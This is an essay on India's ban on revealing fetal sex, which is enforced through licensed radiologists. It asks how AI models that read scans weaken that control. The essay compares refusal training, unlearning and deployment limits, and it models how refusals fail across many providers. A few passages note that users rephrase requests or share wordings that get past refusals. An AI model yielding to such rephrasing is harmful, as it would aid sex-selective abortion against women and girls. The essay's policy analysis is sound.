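# General AI models and bans enforced through licensed professionals

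## How a ban works through licensed professionals

In India it is a crime to tell a pregnant woman, or anybody else, the sex of her fetus. The ban has been in force since 1 January 1996, under what is now the Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act (the PCPNDT Act), to stop parents from aborting girls. It applies to everyone, but finding out the sex of a fetus takes a machine and training, so in practice the state enforces the ban by controlling ultrasound machines and the doctors who use them.

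A gatekeeper is a third party who can prevent a forbidden act by withholding a service or skill, and on whom the law therefore places duties. A radiologist is a professional gatekeeper, whose control rests on scarce training and a licence that the state can take away. Many laws rely on such professionals and assume that people with the skill also hold the licence. General-purpose AI models weaken that assumption. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, are trained on broad data and perform many tasks, including some their developers never set out to teach. If such a model can read a scan, a family that has the image no longer needs the radiologist's cooperation.

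India's ban is thirty years old and probably the best documented of its type, so it is a good case for studying the role professionals originally played in enforcing the law.

### Why the sex of a fetus became forbidden knowledge

Many Indian families want at least one son. Tabaie (2017), in *Stopping female feticide in India*, attributes the low standing of daughters to women's lower earnings, inheritance through the male line, and dowry, the payment a bride's family makes to the groom's. In 1975 the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi introduced amniocentesis, a test on fetal cells drawn from the womb with a needle, to detect congenital defects. By the mid-1980s, clinics in Maharashtra, Punjab and Haryana were largely using it to find and abort female fetuses, according to *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, a handbook for doctors from the Ministry of Health and Family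 Welfare. Some clinics advertised the test as a saving: "Spend only Rs. 500 now, save Rs. 500,000 (on dowry) later." Ultrasound made it even easier to determine a fetus's sex because it needs neither a needle nor a laboratory.

India counts the sex ratio at birth as girls per 1,000 boys, and about 950 is normal. *Missing Girls in India*, a study of hospital births across eleven decades, found a ratio of 935 up to 1979 and 892 from 1980 on, a fall that coincided with the arrival of ultrasound. The shortage is worst in families with daughters and no son. A survey of 1.1 million households, which the census office commissioned in 1998, found 871 girls per 1,000 boys among first children, 759 among second children whose elder sibling was a girl, and 718 among third children with two elder sisters. *Cultural and Social Bias Leading to Prenatal Sex Selection* points out that smaller families may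 make this worse, because parents who want few children have fewer chances of having a son. The latest official figures, which Supreme Court justice Sanjay Karol (2026) cites in *Dr. Ramesh versus State of Maharashtra & Anr*, show a somewhat better ratio, up from 896 in 2015–17 to 918 in 2022–24. It would take population studies to determine whether the ban caused any of that improvement.

The first restriction covered only government hospitals. According to gfiles, an Indian magazine on government, the national health minister banned sex-determination tests there in 1978, and private clinics then took up the business so quickly that by the early 1980s many gynaecologists made their living from it. Women's groups protested against the tests, and in 1988 Maharashtra became the first state to ban them in private clinics as well.

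The campaigners wanted the law to stop anyone from telling a woman the sex of her fetus, while leaving scans and legal abortion available to her. *A compilation of writings*, from CEHAT, a health research group that took part in the campaign, recounts that they did not ask for a total ban on the diagnostic techniques because doctors needed them to find genetic abnormalities and other disease. They also did not want to change the abortion law, which since 1971 had allowed abortion on certain grounds.

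Parliament passed a similar national Act on 20 September 1994, and the government brought it into force on 1 January 1996, according to the official record, India Code's *The Pre-conception and Pre-natal Diagnostic Techniques (Prohibition of Sex Selection) Act, 1994* (1994). The Act uses the term "female foeticide" for the practice, but rights groups now prefer "sex-selective abortion", according to People's Archive of Rural India's *Pre-Conception & Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act, 1994*.

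Enforcement was slow to start. In 2000 CEHAT, the researcher Sabu George and a women's organisation petitioned the Supreme Court to make the government apply the law. The Court ordered nine manufacturers to hand over five years of sales records, which officials used to build a database of about 11,200 ultrasound machines. It also told officials to seal any machine in use without registration. Parliament then amended the Act, with effect from February 2003. The amendments extended it to methods of choosing sex before conception, brought ultrasound explicitly under it, made detailed records compulsory and restricted machine sales to registered buyers.

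### Registration, records and the licence

The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare tells doctors on the opening page of its handbook, "Sex selection is possible only because you say YES." The rest of the enforcement system follows from that premise.

Before a clinic opens, its owner must apply for a certificate from the Appropriate Authority, the official or panel that each state appoints to run the Act. Depending on the district, this may be the chief medical officer or the district magistrate. The application lists the make and model of every machine and the names, qualifications and registration numbers of the doctors who will use them. A certificate lasts five years, and the owner cannot transfer it. A machine still in its packing needs a registered address, and a van that carries a portable scanner counts as a clinic and needs its own certificate. Only gynaecologists, imaging specialists,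 and other registered doctors with the required training or experience may operate the equipment, which excludes practitioners of traditional medicine.

The clinic completes a record called Form F for every ultrasound scan of a pregnant woman. The doctor enters her name, age and address, the stage of the pregnancy, who referred her, and the medical reason for the scan, ticked from a printed list of 23. The form also has spaces for the number and ages of her living sons and daughters, which would let an inspector identify women with daughters and no son, who are the most likely to be under pressure. The doctor records the result and the name of whoever received it. At the end of the form, the woman signs a declaration that she does not want to know the sex of her fetus, and the doctor signs a statement that they "have neither detected nor disclosed the sex of her fetus". Clinics report to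 the Authority by the fifth of every month and keep their copies for two years, according to a checklist for radiologists in *PC-PNDT* (Thakker and Jankharia, 2008).

Much of the Act's force comes from how it treats incomplete records. Under section 4(3), any deficiency or inaccuracy in the record counts as a breach of section 5 or section 6, which ban disclosing and determining fetal sex, unless the person who did the scan proves otherwise. A doctor with an incomplete form is therefore in much the same position as one accused of revealing the sex of a fetus. This apparently harsh rule makes sense because disclosure is hard to prove. It can be a word or a gesture in a closed room, between people who all want it kept quiet. When the gynaecologists' federation challenged the rule, the Supreme Court upheld it in 2019 on roughly this ground, reasoning that the records are often the only check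 on what a clinic does.

Dr. Ramesh, the appellant in the 2026 case, ran a sonography centre in Maharashtra. In March 2016 the Authority suspended the centre's registration and seized its machine over errors and blanks in his forms, which he called technical and inadvertent. He later got the machine and the registration back, but the prosecution continued. In June 2026, ten years after it began, Karol dismissed his appeal against it.

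A doctor faces up to three years in prison for a first offence and a fine of up to 10,000 rupees, the price of twenty tests at the rate in the old advertisement. A repeat offence carries up to five years and 50,000 rupees. The Authority also reports the doctor to the state medical council, which can suspend the doctor's registration as soon as a court frames charges, before any verdict. The council removes the doctor from the register for five years after a first conviction and permanently after a second.

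The Authority can also close a clinic without waiting for a criminal court. *Dr. Kriti Singh Bisht & Another vs District Magistrate & Others* (Tiwari, 2026), an order of the Uttarakhand High Court, describes one such case. The clinic registered in January 2017, and officials later inspected it and found irregularities. In September 2018 they sent the owners a notice to explain themselves, and the owners replied eleven days later. An advisory committee met in November, and the district magistrate cancelled the registration in February 2019. The owners' petition against the cancellation was still before the court in November 2026.

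The Authority that registers clinics also investigates them. Karol (2026), in *State of Uttar Pradesh and Another v. Brij Pal Singh and Another*, ruled in August that the police may not investigate offences under the Act on their own, partly because they lack the medical and technical knowledge. They may assist if the Authority asks. Police who find evidence of a sex test while investigating another crime must pass it on, according to a supplementary opinion summarised in LiveLaw's *Police Cannot Register FIR And Conduct Investigation For PC-PNDT Act Offences*. The Authority may search any place, not just a clinic. It knows where the clinics are because it registered them, and it can read their forms, but it has no similar information about private houses.

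### A ban on everyone, a watch on professionals

The ban's wording is much broader than this enforcement machinery. The 1994 text, as the ministry's handbook quotes it, barred only a "person conducting prenatal diagnostic procedures" from communicating the sex of the fetus. Section 5(2) now begins "No person including the person conducting pre-natal diagnostic procedures", and it covers communication "by words, signs or in any other manner". In section 6, clause (a) binds clinics and laboratories, and clause (b) forbids anyone to conduct a diagnostic technique to determine sex. Read literally, section 5(2) applies to a neighbour who looks at a scan and says the fetus is a boy, just as it applies to a radiologist.

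What the state can do about the neighbour is another matter. The duty to keep records falls on whoever performs the ultrasound. Section 23(1), with its three years in prison, applies to doctors, clinic owners and clinic staff. Section 23(3) covers people who seek out a test, typically the husband or his relatives, with up to three years and 50,000 rupees for a first offence and an exemption for a woman who acted under compulsion. An outsider who merely reads the picture and talks seems to fall under neither. What remains is the residual penalty for breaches that have no specific one, at most three months in prison and a fine of 1,000 rupees, plus a daily fine if the breach continues. No council can strike the neighbour off a register, and there is no form for the neighbour to leave blank. (Whether a company that offers an AI model counts as a "person" who communicates is a question for the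 courts and for newer laws.)

### Three steps in one pair of hands

A radiologist who reveals the sex of a fetus has to obtain an image, interpret it, and decide to disclose what it shows. Obtaining the image requires an ultrasound machine, someone who can handle the probe, and a fetus that is far enough along and lying the right way. The earliest point is around four months, according to the ministry's handbook. Interpreting the image requires recognising the anatomy. Disclosing the sex takes no skill, so the law has to influence the doctor's willingness to do it.

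The declaration on Form F already separates interpreting from disclosing with the words "neither detected nor disclosed". Not detecting the sex is difficult, because a doctor who is checking a fetus for structural defects may well see it without looking for it. The handbook allows for this by requiring doctors to tell the woman that they will not disclose the sex even if they learn it by accident. Some interpretation therefore happens anyway, and the ban depends on doctors staying silent afterwards, which the threat to their licence is meant to ensure.

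Registration of machines and limits on who may buy them control access to ultrasound images, but these controls are sometimes evaded. *Online tech sales fuel sex-selective abortions in India*, by Mishra and Jain, reports that unregulated online sales of portable ultrasound devices are feeding covert networks for sex determination and abortion. Interpretation of the images is controlled only through the qualifications that operators must hold. A separate control was hardly needed while most people who could read a scan also held a licence that they could lose.

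A general-purpose model can take over interpreting such images, to the extent that it reads them correctly. It cannot perform the scan, so the family still needs to obtain an image, but a lawful scan done for another reason also produces images. The model has no licence that a medical council could suspend for disclosure, and no inspector checks its forms. Any restraint has to come from the developer that trained the model or the company that offers it.

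Other activities depend on licensed people in the same way, but a model can supply more of some than of others. India's law on organ transplants, which Karol compared with the PCPNDT Act in the *Brij Pal Singh* judgment, has a very similar rule on who may bring a prosecution. But a transplant needs a surgeon to operate, and text can't replace that. With prescription drugs, a model might supply the doctor's judgment, but a pharmacist still has to hand over the pills. Legal advice, which many countries reserve at least partly to licensed lawyers, consists almost entirely of words, so a model could supply nearly all of it. Determining fetal sex falls somewhere between drugs and legal advice, because somebody has to obtain an image but everything after that is information. The rules also differ in their aims, since those on legal practice exist largely to protect clients from bad answers, whereas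 the radiologist's duty is to withhold a correct one.

### What might stand in for the professional's silence

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests without removing the underlying ability. It is the available substitute closest to the doctor's position, since the model could read the scan but does not disclose what it shows. The doctor stays silent at least partly for fear of the medical council, while a model declines only because training made that the likely response. The safeguard therefore depends on how well the training holds up when users rephrase or disguise what they want.

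Capability suppression is any attempt to make a model unable, not merely unwilling, to perform a task. Developers can try data filtering, which leaves material out of the training data so that the model never learns the task, or unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it loses specific knowledge or skills. Medicine has no equivalent, because a radiologist trained to check a fetus for malformed genitals can also tell its sex. Suppressing this skill in a model would also stop it from helping Indian doctors determine sex lawfully, which they may do when diagnosing sex-linked diseases such as haemophilia.

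A deployment restriction limits who may use a model, where, or for what, without changing the model itself. A company might offer scan reading only to clinics whose registration it has checked, or switch the function off for users in India. Like the rule that manufacturers may sell ultrasound machines only to registered buyers, such a restriction requires someone to control the supply. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control on release, because anyone can then download, run and modify the model's parameters.

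## When control through intermediaries should succeed or fail, in theory

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for wrongs they neither commit nor chiefly profit from, but might be able to prevent. The main cases were financial. A company that issues securities needs an audit and a lawyer's opinion, so an accountant or lawyer who suspects fraud can stop the deal by declining to sign.

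Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four conditions that Kraakman set for such duties. In slightly plainer words, they are:

- The misconduct is serious, and the penalties that a state can realistically impose on wrongdoers do not deter it.
- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers".
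- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent people, whose dealings with the gatekeeper become slower or less trusting.

How much a gatekeeper has to know depends on the role. A bouncer turns people away on a simple ground and needs to know little else about them. A chaperone has a long relationship with a client and can monitor and influence what the client does, as an accountant might. Kraakman's remaining type, the whistleblower, reports suspicions to the authorities. Under India's ban, a radiologist is mostly a bouncer. Radiologists must tell nobody the sex of the fetus, so they don't have to work out which couples would abort a girl. Only the exception for sex-linked disease requires a chaperone's judgement.

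### The radiologist as gatekeeper

Ordinary penalties fall short in India because nobody at an ultrasound scan has a reason to report that the fetus's sex was disclosed, except perhaps the woman, who may be under pressure from the others. To police parents directly, the state would have to investigate millions of pregnancies. Ultrasound machines are far fewer and easier to track.

Radiologists also have little reason of their own to refuse. *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) notes that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent. This is a large part of why they are worth recruiting. A radiologist, however, can charge for the forbidden answer, so the threat to the licence has to outweigh the fee.

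Doctors can have reasons besides money to give patients what they ask for. Darrow (2014), in *Pharmaceutical Gatekeepers*, applies Kraakman's theory to American doctors who prescribe drugs with little effect, and points to patients who ask for a drug by name and appointments too short for an argument. A prescription satisfies the patient and ends the appointment, and a hint about the baby's sex presumably does the same. Darrow calls licensing schemes "second-level" gatekeepers because they regulate the doctors who regulate the patients. India's medical councils have that role.

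Radiologists can be expected to have a mixed record on reliability. A family that one clinic refuses can try another, and it needs only one doctor who will tell it what the scan shows. But the number of clinics is limited, each could lose its registration, and few people outside them can read a scan. The system can still work with some dishonest doctors, as long as they are rare and hard to find.

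The radiologist detects the request without effort, since it comes from somebody in the same room. It is harder for the state to find out whether the radiologist gave in, and it uses Form F to make this easier.

### The developer as gatekeeper

A company that runs a general-purpose model probably has a stronger incentive than the radiologist to uphold the ban. It earns almost nothing from answering a question about one more scan, and a news story about its model helping families to abort girls could do it a lot of harm. Still, refusals annoy customers. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expect some developers to release models without safeguards because safeguards can make the product worse. They cite Mistral, which released some model weights without safeguards so that users could "test and refine moderation".

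People disagree about how far the law should supply the missing motive. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, under government oversight, certify developers who opt in. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over what their customers do with their models. Ramakrishnan (2026) worries more that society already relies heavily on developers to discover and reduce the risks of their own models. Ramakrishnan argues that liability after the fact is inadequate and in some respects perverse, so government bodies or neutral experts should check the developers' work beforehand.

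Two American cases show how liability can backfire by discouraging companies from screening content. In 1991 the online service CompuServe escaped liability for a defamatory newsletter because the court believed, wrongly, that it could not screen what users uploaded. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy as a publisher, liable for a user's post, because it did screen its message boards. As Zittrain recounts, the second court acknowledged that Prodigy might now want to become more passive. Congress soon overrode the decision by statute. A badly drafted duty on AI companies could likewise leave a company that looks for requests to determine fetal sex worse off than one that never looks.

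Software can easily check every request as it arrives, but it can't see the person asking, as a doctor can. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of a question about how to hack a network, which may come from a criminal or a security professional. A company could avoid this problem by acting as a bouncer and refusing everyone who asks for the sex of a fetus. But parents in many countries may lawfully ask, as may a doctor in India who is looking for haemophilia. To tell lawful requests from unlawful ones, the company would have to act as a chaperone and know where its users are, who holds a licence and what they have asked before.

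An AI company could also become a whistleblower. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a proposal to make corporate gatekeepers report clients they suspect, as under the rules against money laundering, but not do anything else to stop the wrongdoing. An AI company under such a duty would be informing on pregnant women, among others. Laidlaw complains, with some force here, that those who use the traditional theory concentrate on the misconduct of the people being screened and pay little attention to their rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression.

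All of this assumes that the user cannot go elsewhere, and on this point the developer is much the weaker gatekeeper of the two. Zittrain gives the example of Grokster, a file-sharing program whose company closed after the US Supreme Court ruled against it in 2005 for encouraging copyright infringement. The program still worked for everyone who had it, and people could find near-identical software elsewhere, some of it from amateurs with no business to lose. An open-weight model is in much the same position once people have downloaded it.

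The law could also try to use cloud companies as gatekeepers, since many users rent the computing power needed to run a large model. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI after training, reviews proposals that would make these companies check their customers' identities and keep records, as banks do. It points out that this suits training better than everyday use, because training involves a few large, identifiable customers with long-running jobs, whereas use consists of many small requests, often generated by programs. The survey also reports an argument that capable open-weight models have made this kind of control partly obsolete, because people no longer have to run such models through a handful of cloud providers. For a family with one ultrasound picture, the cloud company looks like an even worse gatekeeper than the developer, since it would see less of what the family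 was asking.

### A protection that nobody repealed

Kraakman's theory assumes that the gatekeeper has something the wrongdoer needs. *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) describes what happens when cheaper technology removes that need.

Surden starts from the idea, popularised by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, that law is only one of several things that regulate behaviour by making it harder or less attractive. The others include prices, social norms and what Surden calls structure, which is the physical and technical state of the world. Some structural constraints are deliberate, like a fence. Others are latent, meaning that nobody designed them and they exist only because an act happens to be difficult.

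Court records are the clearest example. A case file might contain someone's social security number and bank details, and the file was public. But to find them, a stranger had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the right boxes and read through thousands of pages. Few people bothered, so legislators had no pressing reason to decide whether such details deserved protection. Then courts put searchable files online. For the people named in them, the effect was much the same as repealing a privacy law, although no legislature had voted to do so. Surden thought the same might happen with DNA sequencing. In 2007 it was too expensive for anyone to sequence a stranger's genes on a whim, and that expense protected genetic privacy much as a law would.

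The loss can be abrupt when control depends on a structural constraint, which prevents an act instead of punishing it. A speed limit deters drivers with the prospect of a fine, and they break it by varying amounts, whereas a car that cannot exceed 100 miles per hour leaves no violation to punish. Structural constraints tend to be all or nothing, so once the obstacle is gone, people move from hardly ever doing the thing to doing it freely.

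India's ban does not fit this pattern perfectly, since on paper it already binds everyone. But the legislature left enforcement against people outside the licensed professions to circumstance, and they seem to face only the light residual penalty. This hardly mattered while they could not read scans. If a model can read scans, the ban remains law but loses much of its practical force.

How much force the ban loses depends on how easily families can get an ultrasound image. The state deliberately restricted how ultrasound machines are bought and registered, so these rules are closer to Surden's fence than to the court files that happened to be hard to reach. If images remain hard to get, making them easy to interpret may change less than the court-records example suggests.

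Surden advises looking for latent constraints before the technology that removes them becomes widespread, and then deciding openly whether a law should replace them. The law can be narrower than the old constraint, which blocked harmless acts along with harmful ones. For example, the scarcity of people who can read scans also keeps a mother from understanding a worrying scan of her baby's heart, and no one would want a law to do that.

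### The price that lawful users pay

Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to judge whether a narrower rule is narrow enough. Nearly every attempt to stop people from misusing AI also obstructs people with good purposes, and they call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They estimate it by multiplying two ratios:

Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

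Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the value it destroys. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people ask a model about fetal scans, that 50 of them mean to abort a girl, and that each of those 50 requests does ten times as much harm as an ordinary request does good. The value ratio is 50/950 × 10, or about 0.53. If a company refuses every question about fetal scans, it blocks all the harmful requests and all the harmless ones, so the targetedness ratio is 1 and the product is still 0.53. The refusal destroys nearly twice as much value as the harm it prevents. A filter that stops 90% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones has a targetedness ratio of 9, which raises the product to about 4.7.

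The result depends mostly on the factor of ten, which has to come from intuitive judgement. People who disagree about how bad sex selection is will not agree on a number. The formula is still useful for comparing two restrictions on the same request, because the value ratio is the same for both and only the targetedness differs.

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer limiting the harm or punishing the culprit to restricting the technology itself, because more of the facts are known by then. They think restrictions on the technology make sense when those later measures are not enough, when the harm is very large, or when the restriction barely affects lawful use. In one of their cases, two researchers changed a drug-discovery program to reward toxicity. Within hours, on a 2015 laptop, it listed over 40,000 toxins, some of them predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. Anderljung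 and Hazell would put such programs behind a controlled service that filters and logs what they produce. They concede that determined people could build their own, but argue that it is still worth reducing the number who can.

They also say that controls outside AI, such as making chemical suppliers screen their orders, probably matter more in this case, because a list of toxins does harm only if someone makes one of them. Similarly, controlling ultrasound machines may matter more than controlling the models that interpret the scans. The comparison is imperfect because a clinic has good reason to scan a pregnant woman, whereas a chemical supplier has little reason to send nerve-agent ingredients to a stranger.

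### Adapting to the skill instead of withholding it

Bernardi and colleagues doubt that limits on models will be enough for long. Training gets cheaper, so the number of developers to supervise keeps growing. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Some of these developers will skip safeguards, some users will remove them, and thieves may take the models that companies keep private.

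Their answer is to complement restrictions with adaptation, which means reducing the harm that follows once a capability has spread. They divide adaptation by the stage at which it acts. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive, defence stops the use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. In one of their examples, criminals use AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can hide its staff's contact details (avoidance), train them to spot the emails (defence) and plant false documents among the real ones, so that a thief cannot tell which are real (remedy).

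Sex selection is a harder case. Avoidance could mean heavier penalties for relatives who seek a test, or changing the reasons for wanting a son, including the dowry and inheritance customs that Tabaie describes. Defence would have to work after a family learns the sex and before an abortion. It could include protecting women from pressure at home, but checking their reasons for an abortion would conflict with the legal access that the Indian campaigners were careful to preserve. Remedy can do little after the abortion, so nearly everything depends on avoidance, and on its slowest form, changing the reasons families want sons.

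The usual defence of restrictions is that they give society time to adapt, and Bernardi and colleagues accept this argument. They recommend staged release, in which a company widens access to a new model step by step. They also want governments to use the lead that the most advanced models have over widely available ones. For example, defenders with the better model could fix computer security flaws before attackers get a model that can exploit them.

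The delay's usefulness depends on what people do with it. A software flaw can be repaired in days, but Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. A preference for sons seems more like smoking than like a software flaw. If open-weight models catch up within months or a couple of years, the delay would not change many families' minds, but it could give a legislature time to close the gap in penalties for outsiders, or hospitals time to decide which images patients take home.

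### Twenty providers

A restriction weakens as users have more providers to choose from. Suppose k companies offer a model that can read a scan, and each independently blocks a forbidden request with probability q. A user who tries them all succeeds unless every company refuses, so the probability of success is 1 − q^k.

With q = 0.99, a single company stops 99 requests in 100. If the user can try 20 companies (k = 20), the chance of success is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. With 69 companies, the chance is just over one half. If the user has access to one unrestricted copy of a capable model, q is zero for that copy and success is certain, however reliably the other companies stop requests.

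Adding gatekeepers strengthens a ban when a wrongdoer needs all of them and weakens it when any one is enough. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2010) describes the lawyers, bankers and accountants on a securities deal as "an interacting web of protection against wrongdoing". If the deal needs three signatures and each signatory independently catches half of all frauds, one fraud in eight gets through. But if three AI companies each independently refuse half of all forbidden requests, a user who tries all three succeeds seven times in eight. A family also needs only one willing radiologist, but it can visit only so many clinics because each visit takes time and money and exposes it to another witness, whereas asking another model takes seconds.

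Independence is the weakest assumption in the calculation. Companies train their models in similar ways, so a request that one model refuses may well fail with the others. If all twenty refuse the same requests, the user's chance stays at 1% even after trying them all. But similarity also helps users who share what they learn. If somebody posts a wording that works on every model, everyone who reads the post succeeds at the first attempt. The k attempts also don't have to involve different companies, since a user can rephrase a question twenty times to the same model, unless the company notices and closes the account.

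Companies also differ in how careful they are. Suppose nineteen of the twenty become ten times stricter and block 99.9% of requests, while the last lets half of them through. The restriction as a whole becomes much weaker, because the persistent user's chance of success rises from 18% to about 51%.

Refusals can still prevent most misuse, even when they stop none of the determined users, because most people do not try twenty companies. Suppose 1,000 families would ask a model if it answered freely. Of these, 900 give up after one refusal and 100 try all twenty companies, each of which blocks 99% of requests. About 9 of the casual families and 18 of the persistent ones succeed, for a total of 27 instead of 1,000. If an unrestricted copy is also available but only the persistent families find it, all 100 of them succeed, and the total is still only 109. The estimate depends on how many families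 are casual, and a family with two daughters that badly wants a son may be persistent.

### Predictions that evidence can test

If this reasoning is right, closing one route should move part of the practice elsewhere. Researchers have measured such displacement in China. In India, a ban that only displaced sex selection would end it in registered clinics but leave the sex ratio at birth roughly unchanged. A lasting improvement in the ratio that changes in family size or attitudes could not explain would be evidence against the claim that such bans always fail.

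The ban should also work best on the families who care least about having a son. If friction mainly deters casual users, the sex ratio should recover first among first children and last among third children with two elder sisters, where the shortage of girls was worst. If families with two daughters respond just as much as the others, then either determined users like the one in the twenty-provider calculation are rarer than pessimists suppose, or clinics are better gatekeepers than one would expect from the number of alternative providers.

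As AI models refuse more strictly, they should increasingly burden lawful users, including doctors looking for haemophilia and parents worried about a malformation. The burden should be greatest where a company knows least about who is asking. Tests can measure this directly by asking the same model forbidden and permitted questions about the same image and counting how often it refuses each kind.

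Determined users' access should depend on the least careful provider. When a leading company tightens its rules, casual requests should fall, but persistent users should succeed about as often as before if they can get a capable open-weight model. If Surden is right about sudden losses, the ban should weaken sharply once models read scans reliably and families can get the images. If families still can't get the images, enforcement against unregistered ultrasound machines should matter as much as it did before the models were available.

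## What population studies show about bans on sex selection

In 1991 India had 945 girls for every 1,000 boys among children aged six or under. The number fell to 927 by 2001, five years after the national ban took effect, and to 919 by 2011, according to census figures that Karol cites in the *Dr. Ramesh* judgment. Many people concluded that the law had failed. In 2011 the country's home secretary, G. K. Pillai, said that everything the government had tried over the previous 40 years had failed.

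But a falling ratio doesn't prove that a law had no effect, because the ratio might have fallen further without it. Ultrasound was getting cheaper during those years, and families were getting smaller. To estimate what the law did, researchers need to compare the people it affected with people who lived through the same years without the same change in the law.

### One state with a head start

Nandi and Deolalikar (2013), in *Does a Legal Ban on Sex-Selective Abortions Improve Child Sex Ratios?*, used Maharashtra as a comparison group. The state had banned sex tests in private clinics in 1988, so when a very similar national Act came into force in 1996, it changed the law in nearly all of India but made little difference in Maharashtra. They compared the 1991 and 2001 censuses for more than half a million villages and about 1,500 towns, using the child sex ratio, which is the number of girls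 per 1,000 boys among children aged six or under. Unlike the sex ratio at birth, it also reflects deaths in early childhood.

Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change over time in each group and subtracts one change from the other. In Maharashtra's villages the average ratio fell from 966.7 to 938.3, a drop of 28.4. In the villages of the neighbouring states it fell from 969.6 to 962.1, a drop of 7.5. The estimated effect of the new law is the gap between the two:

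(−7.5) − (−28.4) = 20.9

On this reasoning, the neighbouring states had about 21 more girls per 1,000 boys in 2001 than they would have had without the Act. Comparing changes instead of levels removes the effect of permanent differences between the two groups, such as language or long-standing customs. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally during the decade, such as cheaper ultrasound.

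Nandi and Deolalikar put the same idea into a regression, which lets them adjust for other things that changed in each village:

ratio = τ × Law + village effect + year effect + other factors + error

Law is 1 if a ban covered the village in that census year and 0 if not. It is 1 in both years for Maharashtra and goes from 0 to 1 everywhere else, so τ (tau) measures the effect of the 1996 Act. The other factors include literacy, caste, farmland, schools, roads, electricity and health services. The results for villages, in girls per 1,000 boys, were as follows:

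| Villages compared | Change in Maharashtra | Change in newly covered states | Estimated effect (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-districts touching the state border | −20.3 | −13.5 | 13.1, not significant |
| Border districts, leaving out those sub-districts | −26.6 | −6.8 | 19.9, weakly significant |
| Maharashtra and all neighbouring states | −28.4 | −7.5 | 21.7 |
| Maharashtra and all other major states | −28.4 | −8.8 | 23.3, or 13.7 in the most flexible model |

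Another sample, which left out the border districts altogether, gave the highest estimate, 26.4 girls per 1,000 boys. This is the top of the paper's headline range of 14 to 26.

The results for towns were weaker. Three of the four samples had only a few hundred towns each, and their estimates, between 17 and 20, were not statistically significant. The fourth sample, which included all 1,447 towns, gave a statistically significant estimate of 13.9. The estimates for towns are about as large as those for villages, so the smaller samples' results were not significant mostly because they were imprecise.

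Nandi and Deolalikar calculate that without the Act India would have had at least 106,000 fewer girls. They get about 81,500 from the rural estimate of 13.7 girls per 1,000 boys and add 24,500 for towns by assuming the same effect there. The total seems too small for an effect of that size. At that rate, 106,000 girls would correspond to about 7.7 million boys, but the 2001 census counted roughly 85 million boys of that age in India. The paper's short note on the calculation does not explain the gap, so the range of 14 to 26 is a better guide to the study's findings than the total.

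Nandi and Deolalikar also found, in their most flexible model, that the sex ratio in villages that gained a registered medical practitioner during the decade fell by about 8 girls per 1,000 boys relative to similar villages. They suggest that a local doctor made tests and abortions easier to get. If so, members of the profession that the law relied on to enforce the ban were still providing the service.

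### Why the estimate is positive

The ratio did not improve in the newly covered states. The estimate is positive because the ratio fell much faster in Maharashtra, which had a ban for the whole decade. This counts as a success for the 1996 Act only if the ratio in the neighbouring states would otherwise have fallen about as fast as it did in Maharashtra.

Nandi and Deolalikar checked this assumption, which economists call parallel trends, against household surveys in which mothers listed their past births. In one series they saw a clear break in Maharashtra after 1988 and a mild rise elsewhere from 1996, as one would expect if both bans worked. But the yearly figures fluctuated, partly because the samples were small and mothers misremembered, and Nandi and Deolalikar call the evidence "not fully conclusive".

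Maharashtra is also a single state. If anything else peculiar to it lowered its ratio in the 1990s, such as a faster spread of ultrasound clinics, the method would count the difference as an effect of the national law. Adding thousands more villages doesn't help, because they are all in the same state.

A ban whose effect wears off would cause a subtler problem. Suppose that Maharashtra's ban added 20 girls per 1,000 boys at first, but clinics learned to evade it within ten years. The ban would have raised Maharashtra's ratio of girls to boys in 1991 but no longer by 2001. The estimated effect in the neighbouring states would then be 20 even if the 1996 Act had done nothing there.

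Other flaws lower the estimate. Some of the Maharashtra children in the 1991 census were born before the state's ban, and some of the children elsewhere in the 2001 census were born before the national one, which reduces the measured difference between the groups. If the national Act also led Maharashtra to enforce its own law better, the estimate would miss that part of the benefit too.

The border result can be used to argue that the ban worked or that it didn't. Nandi and Deolalikar point out that before 1996 a couple in a Maharashtra border village could visit a clinic in the next state. If most couples did this, the state's ban had little effect near the border. Tests then became harder to get on both sides in 1996, so the two sides would have changed together. That would be displacement, but the study had no data on who crossed. A sceptic could reply that villages a few miles apart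 make the fairest comparison, and that the larger gaps elsewhere reflect differences between the states. The border estimate of 13 is too imprecise to settle the matter. It is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but also close to the 13.7 that Nandi and Deolalikar found for the whole country.

### Studies that found little effect

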